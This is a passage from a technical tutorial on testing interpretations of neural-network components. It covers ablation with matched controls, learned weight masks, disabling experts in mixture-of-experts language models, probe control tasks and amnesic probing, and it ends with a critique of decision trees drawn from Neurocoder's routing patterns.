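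In one example, the model read a long text containing several labeled six-digit codes and then had to give the code 964876 for one label. It read the text four times before answering. Zhao and Jones traced the eight slots that each of two memory layers used for every digit of the answer. Most of them held the correct next digit from the correct place in the text. Others held digits from the wrong code or unrelated phrases, such as one about a bottle of water, but the model still produced the right answer by combining the slots.

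Here a slot has a clear label because someone can look up what the model wrote there. But the slot holds data from the text, like the slots of a Neural Turing Machine, not a learned sub-program. The learned weights that turn text into queries and values, and then use what the model retrieves, have no such record to label them by.

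## Testing a reading by removing components

One way to test a reading of a learned sub-program is to remove the sub-program and see which answers go wrong.

Suppose the attention maps of a digit classifier with ten slots suggest that slot 4 is used for 3s and 8s and slot 2 for 1s and 7s. Removing slot 4 should then lower accuracy on 3s and 8s with little effect on the other digits, and removing slot 2 should do the same for 1s and 7s. The table shows one result that would support this reading and one that would refute it, using invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

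| Invented result | Removed | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Other six digits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the reading | Slot 4 | 41 | 36 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Supports the reading | Slot 2 | 3 | 2 | 38 | 29 | 5 |
| Supports the reading | Random slots | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Refutes the reading | Slot 4 | 41 | 36 | 39 | 33 | 37 |
| Refutes the reading | Slot 2 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Refutes the reading | Random slots | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

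Removing slot 4 has the same effect on 3s and 8s in both results, so testing only those digits could not distinguish the two results. Subtracting the average fall on the other eight digits from the average fall on 3s and 8s gives 34.9 points in the first result and 1.8 in the second, where slot 4 matters for every digit. Removing random slots gives a difference of 1.5 points.

Testing slot 2 helps rule out the possibility that any damage to the network would affect 3s and 8s first. These digits look alike, so they may be the hardest for the network to classify. This explanation becomes unlikely if removing another slot lowers accuracy on 1s and 7s but not on 3s and 8s.

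The randomly chosen slots should together have as much weight as slot 4. If slot 4 has an average weight of 0.25, the other nine average about 0.083 each, so a fair comparison removes three of them. But slot 4 was noticed because it has more weight on 3s and 8s than on other digits. Removing it takes more weight away from those images, which could harm their results more even if all ten slots had similar contents. A stricter control is to keep slot 4 and, for each image, remove the same amount of weight from randomly chosen other slots. If this harms results on 3s and 8s just as much, the harm comes from the amount of weight removed rather than the contents of slot 4.

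### Four ways to remove a slot

Suppose a read from $M_U$ blends three slots with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their responses to an image are 4, 2 and 1. The image's match with the retrieved vector is 2.8. Four ways of removing slot 1 give four different results:

| Method | Calculation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Set its weight to zero | $0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1$ | 0.8 |
| Set its weight to zero and rescale the others | $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1$ | 1.6 |
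| Replace its contents with the average of all three slots | $0.5 \times 2.33 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1$ | 1.97 |
| Swap its contents with those of slot 3 | $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4$ | 1.9 |

Zeroing removes part of the blend without replacing it, which usually weakens the whole component. Rescaling keeps the total weight at 1 but gives the remaining slots more weight than the network gave them. In a layer without a residual program, the two methods can lead to different classes only because slot 1's weight varies between components. If the weight were the same in every component, rescaling would multiply all the class scores by the same number, and both methods would lead to the same class.

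Replacing a slot's contents with an average across slots leaves the weights unchanged, but an average of dissimilar vectors is short. For ten orthonormal slots, its length is 0.32, compared with 1 for each slot. Another option is to keep the contents and replace the slot's weight with its average over all images. The slot then still contributes, but its weight no longer varies with the image, so this tests the routing rather than the slot itself.

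Swapping the contents of two slots keeps both the weights and the stored vectors. If the reading in the digit example is right, swapping the contents of slots 2 and 4 should hurt performance on 1s, 3s, 7s and 8s but not on the other digits. Swapping the keys along with the contents should change only the slot numbers, so it is a useful check on the code.

### What goes wrong in Neurocoder

Anyone who removes a slot from Neurocoder has to say which of the three tables it belongs to, and the equations cause further difficulties.

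A slot in $M_S$ is the hardest to remove cleanly. Suppose three reads each return $z = 2$. The softplus of 2 is 2.13, so the cumulative formula gives singular values of 6.38, 4.25 and 2.13. Suppose also that one slot supplies all of the last $z$ and none of the others. Zeroing that slot makes the last $z$ zero, but the softplus of 0 is 0.69, so the last component keeps a singular value of 0.69. The other two fall to 4.95 and 2.82, because each singular value includes the one after it. Removing a slot that holds a negative number strengthens the components instead. Deleting a component completely requires leaving its term $\sigma_n u_n v_n^\top$ out of the sum.

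Blanking a slot can also change its key. The key network takes row 4 of $M_U$, $M_V$ and $M_S$ together as input, so if someone blanks slot 4 in $M_U$ and the program then recomputes the keys, attention to slot 4 changes in all three tables. Softmax also shifts the weights of all the other slots. Keeping the original keys prevents these changes.

Removing a slot at one reading step can change the attention weights at later steps through the usage record. Suppose three slots have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at step 1 and the same content weights at step 2, with $L = 1$ and a gate of $s = 0.5$. Normally slot 3 is the least used, receives a bonus of 0.3, and has a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.25$ at step 2. If the experimenter zeroes slot 1's weight before the network records it, slot 1 becomes the least used and receives the bonus instead. Slot 3's weight falls to 0.10, even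 though the experimenter changed only slot 1. One solution is to record every attention weight in the intact network and replay those weights during the test, changing only the slot being tested. This also helps when Neurocoder supplies several layers, because damage to one layer changes the input to the next, and therefore its attention.

The residual program $R$ can hide the effect of removing a slot. Suppose the active program gives class A a score of 3 and class B a score of 1, and $R$ adds 1.5 to class A. If removing a slot cuts the active program's score for A to 0, the network still chooses A, by 1.5 to 1, but without $R$ it would choose B. Running the test both with and without $R$ would reveal the effect.

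An experiment by Le and Venkatesh suggests that $R$ learns part of the task, not only what is left over. They trained networks on one pair of digits after another, with a shared output layer. Adding $R$ lowered the final accuracy with all six training methods, by 2 to 9 percentage points. They attribute this to forgetting in $R$, which can forget earlier tasks only if it learned something about them.

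### Masks that find the module

A removal test on slots assumes that a slot is the right unit. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used training to find the units instead. They took an ordinary trained network, froze its weights, and learned which of them a chosen subtask needs. Each weight $w_i$ gets a switch $b_i$ that is either on (1) or off (0):

$$w_i' = b_i w_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}}$$

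The number $l_i$ is learned, and at the start every weight has a 90% chance of being on. The switches then train on examples of the subtask alone, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{subtask} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every switch towards off, so a weight tends to stay only if losing it would hurt the subtask. The switches allow only on and off because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a new function. Gradients cannot pass through a switch that jumps between 0 and 1, so training passes them through a smooth substitute. At the end, the mask keeps the weights with more than a 50% chance of being on.

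Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks reuse one module when they have to do the same operation twice. In their test, a network receives four two-digit numbers and has to output $a + b$ and $c + d$, keeping the last two digits of each sum. The two sums use separate inputs and outputs, but one adder in the hidden layers could serve both. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 1:

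| Network | Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Mask for the first sum | 100 | 1 |
| LSTM | All the other weights | 2 | 100 |
| Feedforward | Mask for the first sum | 100 | 1 |
| Feedforward | All the other weights | 20 | 94 |

The networks had apparently learned addition separately for each sum. Part of this result is trivial, because a mask for the first sum does not need to include the input and output connections of the second. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the inverted test with the input and output connections for both sums in place, removing only the hidden weights that the first sum used. The LSTM still got 97% of the second sums right but only 16% of the first. The feedforward network separated the two less cleanly, getting 62% of the second sums right and 7% of the first.

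They also checked that the method can detect reuse. When they copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable in the hidden layers, the masks overlapped almost completely in those layers. In an image classifier, two masks trained separately for the same pair of classes overlapped by 93%.

To see whether networks separate operations, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network and an LSTM to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a flag. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. A mask that kept only the weights for addition left accuracy on addition at 100% and cut multiplication to 0% in the feedforward network and 3% in the LSTM. But inverting the masks, which removed the weights for one operation and kept the rest, showed that the operations were not independent. In the feedforward network, removing the weights for multiplication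 left addition at only 20%, and in the LSTM, removing either set of weights ruined both operations.

Ordinary networks thus tend to partly separate different operations, but they fail to reuse a module when the same operation is needed again. Whether two subtasks share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same calculation. Csordás and colleagues doubt that built-in modules would solve this. If a module receives several variables packed into one vector, its weights have to select the operands from the right part of the vector, so the same operation on other variables may need different weights.

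Their test on photographs resembles the slot-by-digit table. They trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and removed every weight that those nine did not need, except in the output layer. In a simple image classifier, performance fell by 40% to 60% on the excluded class but only slightly on the others. When the excluded class was "airplane", the network classified airplanes as birds and ships, which often share their blue background. A removal test on digits should likewise record which digits the network gives instead of 3 and 8.

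Béna and Goodman later used a similar mask in their work on pairs of sub-networks before switching to ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues trained similar masks over singular directions in GPT-2. Language models with experts allow a more direct test, because the experts are already separate and the router can skip one.

### Disabling experts in language models

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, estimated the causal effect of each expert on emotion labelling, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. They changed the router's scores by a perturbation of size 1, aimed at expert $i$, and compared the model's output distribution before the change ($P$) and after it ($Q_i$):

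$$CE(e_i) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_i)$$

Experts with a large effect are called "driver experts". Hu and colleagues separately identified "domain experts", which are used often and with high certainty in a given domain. They then weakened each group in three models by multiplying its router scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.8. Weakening the driver experts lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points on emotions and 5 to 9 on mathematics. Weakening the domain experts lowered it by 5 to 7 points on emotions and 1 to 3 on mathematics. On general knowledge, neither change lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points.

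These experts influence the answers, but an expert that matters for all text would also score highly. The tables by Hu and colleagues include no comparison with random experts and no test of whether weakening the mathematics experts also affects emotion labelling. In addition, multiplying an expert's score by 0.8 weakens the expert only if the score is positive, since a score of −2 would rise to −1.6.

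Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used stronger controls. Their method exploits the fact that a model may know the answer to a question in some languages but not in others. For each question, such as which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*), they looked for experts with more routing weight in the languages where the model answered correctly. They subtracted each expert's average weight in each language, and left out the first and last layers and any expert that ranked near the top for many questions. This usually left about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts.

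They disabled these experts together by giving each the lowest router score in its layer, so that the next experts in line took over. They did the same with two control groups:

| Experts disabled | GLM-4.5-Air: correct answers lost | GLM-4.5-Air: wrong answers corrected | Qwen3-30B-A3B: correct answers lost | Qwen3-30B-A3B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
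| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The comparison with another question's experts is more useful because it shows that the selected experts are not simply important for factual questions in general. Both controls match the number of experts but probably not their weight, since the method picks experts with unusually high weight on the question. A weight-matched control, like the one for slots, would show how much of the difference comes from removing more weight.

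Even so, the model kept more than half of its correct answers. Bandarkar and colleagues also tried the reverse, encouraging the router to use the selected experts in every language, and saw no benefit. They conclude that the experts are necessary but not sufficient. They do not claim that the experts store the fact, and an expert could instead perform some step in retrieving it.

An expert may also be too large a unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to a domain's text, based on its activation, its output weights and the expert's routing weight. They then removed the top 10% of neurons for that domain in every layer. All six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests without the top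 code neurons, and at most 1.1% on school mathematics problems without the top mathematics neurons.

Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points, and removing the domain's own neurons did more damage than removing random ones in 94 of 96 comparisons. But a random tenth of the neurons contributes far less in total than the top tenth, so this control also matches the number of neurons removed but not the size of their contribution. Zhou and colleagues also tested each removal only on the matching domain. The models may need some of the same neurons for any fluent text, so removing the "mathematics neurons" might also ruin the code they write. The experiment shows that the models need these neurons for mathematics, but not that the neurons are specific to it.

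The two exceptions show how a score can mislead. Removing the top medical neurons from one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, raised its score on medical questions from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The score rose because the removal changed which answer the model favoured, not because it added medical knowledge.

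*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a stricter experiment on a model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token. The researchers grouped experts into families by their routing and wrote down each family's supposed job before removing anything. An effect counted only if it was selective and larger than the effect of removing the same number of random experts. One family, for Arabic, passed, but most of the other apparent modules did not.

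Routing weight did not predict how important a family was or how selective its effect was. The model still worked without the core of experts that received the most weight. In contrast, the model that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested failed when they suppressed its standing committee.

### When removal changes nothing

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compares removing a single expert that a model normally selects for a concept, such as religion or clock time, with removing a matched expert that has no link to the concept. The researchers found no reliable drop specific to the concept. For clock time, the model already gave 99.98% probability to words for times, so there was little room for the two removals to differ. The researchers also suggest the model may compensate for one missing expert.

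One slot can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose slots 4 and 6 contain nearly the same vector, and either is enough for the network to recognise a 3. Removing only one of them changes nothing, but removing both ruins performance on 3s. Tests of single slots would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the problem, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten slots to 8,128 for the 128 experts in one layer.

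Csordás and colleagues found something similar in their addition experiment. They removed the hidden weights that the mask had selected for one sum but kept all the input and output weights, including those that no mask had selected. Accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums. The mask had identified one sufficient set of weights, but the network evidently contained other weights that could also compute the sum.

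In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can also send a token to a substitute when an expert is disabled. Bandarkar and colleagues noticed that disabling experts sometimes corrected a wrong answer, more often than repeating the question did. They infer that the model can reach an answer by another route. Such rerouting could also keep a right answer right without anyone noticing, so their figures may underestimate how many of the selected experts normally contribute. Fixing the routing during the test helps to detect this. If the answer fails under fixed routing but survives when the router can select substitutes, the substitutes probably made up for the loss.

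The effect of removing experts depends on the layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the highest-weighted experts from OLMoE, which normally uses eight per token, in one layer at a time. In the layers tested from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by less than 0.083, an increase that would multiply the probability of the correct token by about 0.92. In layer 15, removing two raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, a factor of about 0.65. Almost any choice of experts would look unimportant in the earlier layers, so we can learn little about a particular expert from a null result there.

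*Less is MoE* (2026) provides evidence against treating most experts as dispensable. It reports that removing half of the experts throughout Qwen1.5-MoE made the model fail at tasks that require writing out an answer, while removing 25% to 50% of the hidden units inside the experts had almost no effect on performance on most tasks. The model's spare capacity was therefore mainly inside the experts. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) also points out that removing a whole expert cannot reveal this, because it shows whether the expert matters but not how much of it does.

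The choice of test inputs also matters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. On prompts alone, the prediction error rose by less than 10%, so the other 20 experts seemed nearly useless. When the test text included both prompts and answers, the error rose substantially.

If removing slot 4 has no effect on 3s and 8s, the network does not need slot 4 to classify those images, at least for that method of removal and with everything else in place. Slot 4 may still play a part in recognising them when it is present. The next step would be to hold the attention weights fixed, switch off $R$ if the network has one, and remove slot 4 together with the slots whose contents most resemble it. It also helps to measure the gap between the scores for the right digit and the highest-scoring wrong digit, since the gap can shrink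 without the answer changing. If these removals still have no effect, and the same procedure does detect other slots that matter, there is little reason left to call slot 4 the slot for 3s and 8s.

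## Testing a reading by probing

Probing shows what information a part of the network contains, whereas removing a slot tests whether the network depends on it. For stored sub-programs, one useful probe predicts the sub-task from the routing weights, and another predicts it from a component's output.

### What the two probes can establish

A successful probe on the routing weights or on a component's output shows that what was probed varies with the sub-task, but it doesn't identify the component's job. For example, in one version of the first section's toy network with two flags, the modules multiply by 5 and −4, and every answer needs both modules. In the other version, they multiply by 2 and −1, and each module handles one flag alone.

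In both versions the routing weights differ between the flags, so a probe on them identifies the flag with perfect accuracy. Module 1's own output, before weighting, is $5x$ in one version and $2x$ in the other, whichever flag is on. If $x$ has the same range of values under both flags, a probe on this output identifies the flag no better than chance. Both probes therefore give the same results whether or not the modules are specialized. Removing module 1 distinguishes the two versions, because the answers under flag B stay correct only in the specialized one.

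A probe on a component's output is most informative when it shows what information the component has lost. A component cannot add information about the digit beyond what it receives, but it can make that information easier to extract, or drop other information. If a component's role is to separate 3s from 8s, a probe on its output should distinguish them about as well as a probe on its input, but should be much worse than the input probe at distinguishing 1s from 7s.

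The output can also reveal the routing. Component $n$ of Neurocoder outputs $\sigma_n (x \cdot u_n)\, v_n$, whose direction depends on the attention to $M_V$, so a probe could succeed just by recovering the routing weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a skipped expert has no output. If the experimenter records zeros instead, the probe may learn only whether the expert ran. The probe should therefore be trained only on tokens that the expert processed.

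### Ten digits and nine codes

Suppose the ten digits are equally common and each has a fixed routing code, meaning that every image of that digit gets the same attention weights. Suppose also that 0 and 9 share a code, while each of the other eight digits has its own. This simplifies a real case from Le and Venkatesh, who report that 0 and 9 have the same attention pattern for the first five components of their single-step network.

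The best possible probe names the other eight digits every time and guesses between 0 and 9, so its accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

We can also measure what the code contains in bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. For the 20% of images that show a 0 or a 9, the code leaves a choice between two digits, which is one bit. The code therefore carries

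$$3.32 - 0.2 \times 1 = 3.12 \text{ bits}$$

The 90% limit applies to any classifier that uses only the code, but the network also uses the image. Its output is $y = xP$, and a 0 and a 9 with the same $P$ still have different $x$. Suppose one entry of $x$ measures ink at the lower left, where a 0 has some and a 9 has none, and another measures ink across the middle, where a 9 has some and a 0 has none. If $P$ passes the first entry to the score for 0 and the second to the score for 9, the same matrix classifies both digits correctly.

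An ordinary linear classifier is an extreme example. It uses the same matrix for every image, so all ten digits share one code and a probe on that code would score 10%. Yet it classifies about 88% of images correctly on MNIST, the digit dataset that Le and Venkatesh used. They write that 0 and 9 "can only be distinguished by considering more singular vectors", which is true for a person looking at the attention map but not for the network.

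A high score can mislead too. The controller computes the attention weights from the image, which already contains the digit, so the code may just copy that information. If all the slots in each table held the same vector, any weights that sum to 1 would retrieve that vector, and the active program would be identical for every image. The probe would still score 90%, even though the routing had no effect on the output.

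Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, trained a linear probe to predict a prompt's type from OLMoE's routing. Lasy and colleagues did the reverse, predicting the routing from features of the text. Avinash used 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and recorded how often the model used each of 64 experts in each of 16 layers for each prompt. From these 1,024 numbers, the probe correctly identified the type of 92.5% of held-out prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

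Comparisons with shuffled and simulated routing showed that load balancing alone does not produce this pattern. But a probe trained on the words of the prompts might separate code from stories just as well, and Avinash did not train one. The classifier rescaled all 1,024 numbers to the same spread, so an expert whose share varied by 0.001 could count as much as one whose share varied by 0.1. Avinash expected the result, because different tasks produce different hidden states, and does not claim that the experts match human skills.

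### Random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In one, they gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

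They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, and on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's context-free word vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Source of the vectors | Linear probe, real labels | Linear probe, random labels | Nonlinear probe, real labels | Nonlinear probe, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
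| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the nonlinear one learns random labels nearly as well as real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

The control for the digit code needs many kinds of input, because giving each digit a random label would only rename the digits, and a probe that recognizes them would learn the new names just as easily. One could sort the images into 1,000 groups of similar images, 100 per digit, and give each group a random label from 0 to 9. If every image of a digit has the same code, a probe can do no better than choose the most common label among that digit's groups. That would be right about 15% of the time, giving a selectivity of about 75 points. In a real network, the code also varies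 between images of the same digit, and a large probe could use that variation to memorize the groups.

This control tests the probe rather than the router. The network with identical slots would pass it easily, because its code identifies the digit.

Researchers also dispute how well control tasks measure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorization, while in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so memorizing one label per word isn't enough. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels and 94% on real ones. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite ranking. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors can't contain the information needed to predict the random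 labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits that describe the probe. A thousand digit labels take about 3,322 bits on their own. With the routing codes, they take about 200 bits, one for each label that is 0 or 9, plus the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorizes many examples needs a long description, which cancels its advantage. Control tasks remain common, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as a baseline for probes.

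Newer controls test for particular shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when copied back into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

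For digits, one could shuffle the labels among images with the same amount of ink. If the code reflected only the amount of ink, a probe would predict the shuffled labels as well as the real ones.

### Untrained networks and raw pixels

The untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's table comes within a point of ELMo's accuracy on the real labels. The word vectors it receives already contain most of the information about parts of speech, so high accuracy on ELMo's layers is not evidence that training put the information there. However, the linear probe memorizes the random labels less easily from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relies less on word identity when it uses ELMo's second layer.

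To apply this control to digits, one would train the same kind of probe on the attention weights of a Neurocoder with random slots, keys and controller weights. The attention weights would still depend on the image, although the network has learned nothing. If the probe scored 70%, training would account for only 20 of the 90 points. Béna and Goodman warn that retrained readouts can do very well on random recurrent weights, which suggests that such a score is possible.

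The raw input is another baseline. A linear probe on the MNIST pixels gets about 88%, only two points below the routing code. Modern image classifiers get more than 99% from the same pixels, so the comparison has to use the same type of probe for both the pixels and the code. The image has hundreds of numbers and the code may have far fewer, so a fairer baseline would also randomly compress the image to the length of the code before probing it.

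We can also probe for things the code should not contain. If the router just passes on a compressed image, its code will probably reveal the slant and thickness of the strokes as well as the digit. If a probe can find the digit in the code but can't find slant or thickness among images of the same digit, the router has selected information about the digit. That is better evidence for the reading than the 90% alone. The code of the network with identical slots could also pass this test, so passing would not show that the selection matters.

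### Holding out digits

Testing on new images does not show whether a probe has memorized a separate rule for each digit. Suppose someone claims that the routing reflects whether a digit contains a closed loop. The digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 have one, while 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't. It is best to leave out 4 because people write it both ways. With fixed codes, a probe can answer perfectly on new images by learning which codes belong to which group, even if the codes within a group have nothing in common.

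A stricter test trains the probe without 8s and 2s and then tests it on those digits. If the codes are arbitrary, the probe can do no better than chance. If digits with loops have similar codes, it should do better. The test would need to be repeated with other pairs, because success on one pair could easily be luck. The digits 0 and 9 must be either both held out or both included in training, since a probe trained on 0s has already been trained on the code for 9s.

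*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with the reverse question, and puts both in either the training data or the test data. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) goes further and tests its method on whole branches of a hierarchy left out of training.

### Information that the network does not use

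A property can pass all these controls and still have no effect on the network's answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in the language model BERT by erasing properties from its internal vectors. They trained linear probes to predict a property and removed from each vector $h$ the directions that the probes used. For a single direction $w$ this gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

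They repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was about 94%. All figures are in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after erasing as many random directions |
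|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries in BERT far more often than guessing would (about 59%). Yet when Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, erasing the information about phrase boundaries lowered its score by at most 1.5 points. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the erasure did.

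As a further control, they gave the erased labels back to the model in a separate form and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties, so losing the labels could explain the drop in accuracy.

The erasure method can itself lower accuracy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with a finer set of 45 parts of speech. The original method removed 765 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. But removing 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the drop to 14.6% is not evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

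They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for all the others. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 94.0%. So BERT does use these parts of speech, but much less than the drop to 14.6% suggested.

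Erasure also works on the digit code. Replacing the codes for 3s and 8s with their average erases the difference between them. This lowers the best possible probe score from 90% to 80%, because 3s and 8s now share a code too. If the network still separates 3s from 8s as well as before, it doesn't need the routing to distinguish them. As a control, one could shift both codes equally far in the same random direction, which disturbs them but keeps them different.

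Studies from 2026 find the same gap between what probes detect and what models use. In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split its hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features once by their alignment with a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

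The first of these figures is unsurprising, because the shared features had to affect the answer to be on both lists. The 6% is more informative, because it means that the features most closely aligned with the probe had only a small effect on the answers.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, removing features linked only to the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while removing those linked only to the output always did. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, removing the directions the probes used changed behaviour about as little as removing random directions. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer 74% of the time on questions the model had just answered wrongly.

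### Combining probing with removal

Erasing a property links the two kinds of test. If the erasure has no effect on the network's output, the network may still use the property in a nonlinear form, because the methods above remove only what a linear probe can find.

A failed probe is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose two reads each select slot 1 or slot 2, and they select the same slot for one sub-task and different slots for another. A linear probe on the routing weights can classify at most three of the four slot combinations correctly, although the weights determine the sub-task exactly. A small nonlinear probe can classify all four.

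In the table below, a probe succeeds if it beats the controls. Removal matters if it harms the supposed sub-task more than it harms other sub-tasks, and more than a matched random removal does.

| Probe | Removal | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Matters | The reading has good support. The network might still need the component for another reason, so erase only the property and check that the same answers fail. |
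| Succeeds | Does not matter | The information is present, but there is no evidence that the network uses it here. The router may be copying the input, or another component may be compensating. |
| Fails | Matters | The network needs the component for this sub-task, but the information is absent from the part probed or in a form the probe can't detect. Try a nonlinear probe, or probe for the operation instead of the sub-task's name. |
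| Fails | Does not matter | Nothing supports the reading. If both tests work on other components, abandon it. |

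## Why trees drawn from routing patterns mislead

Le and Venkatesh turn the digit classifier's attention into a decision tree, which they say illustrates how the network reasons. In an ordinary decision tree, each node tests the input, the result determines which test comes next, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Neurocoder's tree is drawn the same way, but the network doesn't classify digits by following it.

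The tree comes from the single-step version, whose attention to $M_U$ shows only two patterns, here called A and B. Each component of the active program has one pattern or the other, so a digit gets a string such as ABAAB. The first letter sets the branch at the top of the tree, the second sets the branch below it, and so on. The 2020 tree uses three components and the 2022 tree uses five.

Le and Venkatesh infer that digits under the same node have similar active programs. They say 7 separates early because it looks unique, while 0 and 9 are "unclassifiable" without more components because they have the same string.

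### Same string, different answers

Two digits with the same routing string can't be told apart from the string alone, but a classifier that also sees the image can still separate them. An ordinary linear classifier uses one matrix for every input, and even the identity matrix gives different outputs for the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

Nor does a shared string guarantee a shared program, because the strings leave out attention to $M_V$ and $M_S$.

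The five levels of the tree are not five questions about the image either. If there are only two attention patterns, the network retrieves only two input directions, $u_A$ and $u_B$. For the string ABAAB, the five components add up to

$$u_A\,(\sigma_1 v_1 + \sigma_3 v_3 + \sigma_4 v_4)^\top + u_B\,(\sigma_2 v_2 + \sigma_5 v_5)^\top$$

This sum has rank at most 2. It depends on the image only through $x \cdot u_A$ and $x \cdot u_B$, and the string determines which output directions go with each. If the remaining components use the same two patterns, adding them does not raise the rank. The gates can change the length of a retrieved vector but not its direction. This looks more like the program collapse that Le and Venkatesh expect from single-step reading than like a sequence of decisions.

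### Changing the order of the branches

In the single-step version, the controller emits all its queries at once, so no component's attention depends on another's. Suppose four digits have these strings:

| Digit | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A |
| 8 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 7 | B | B |

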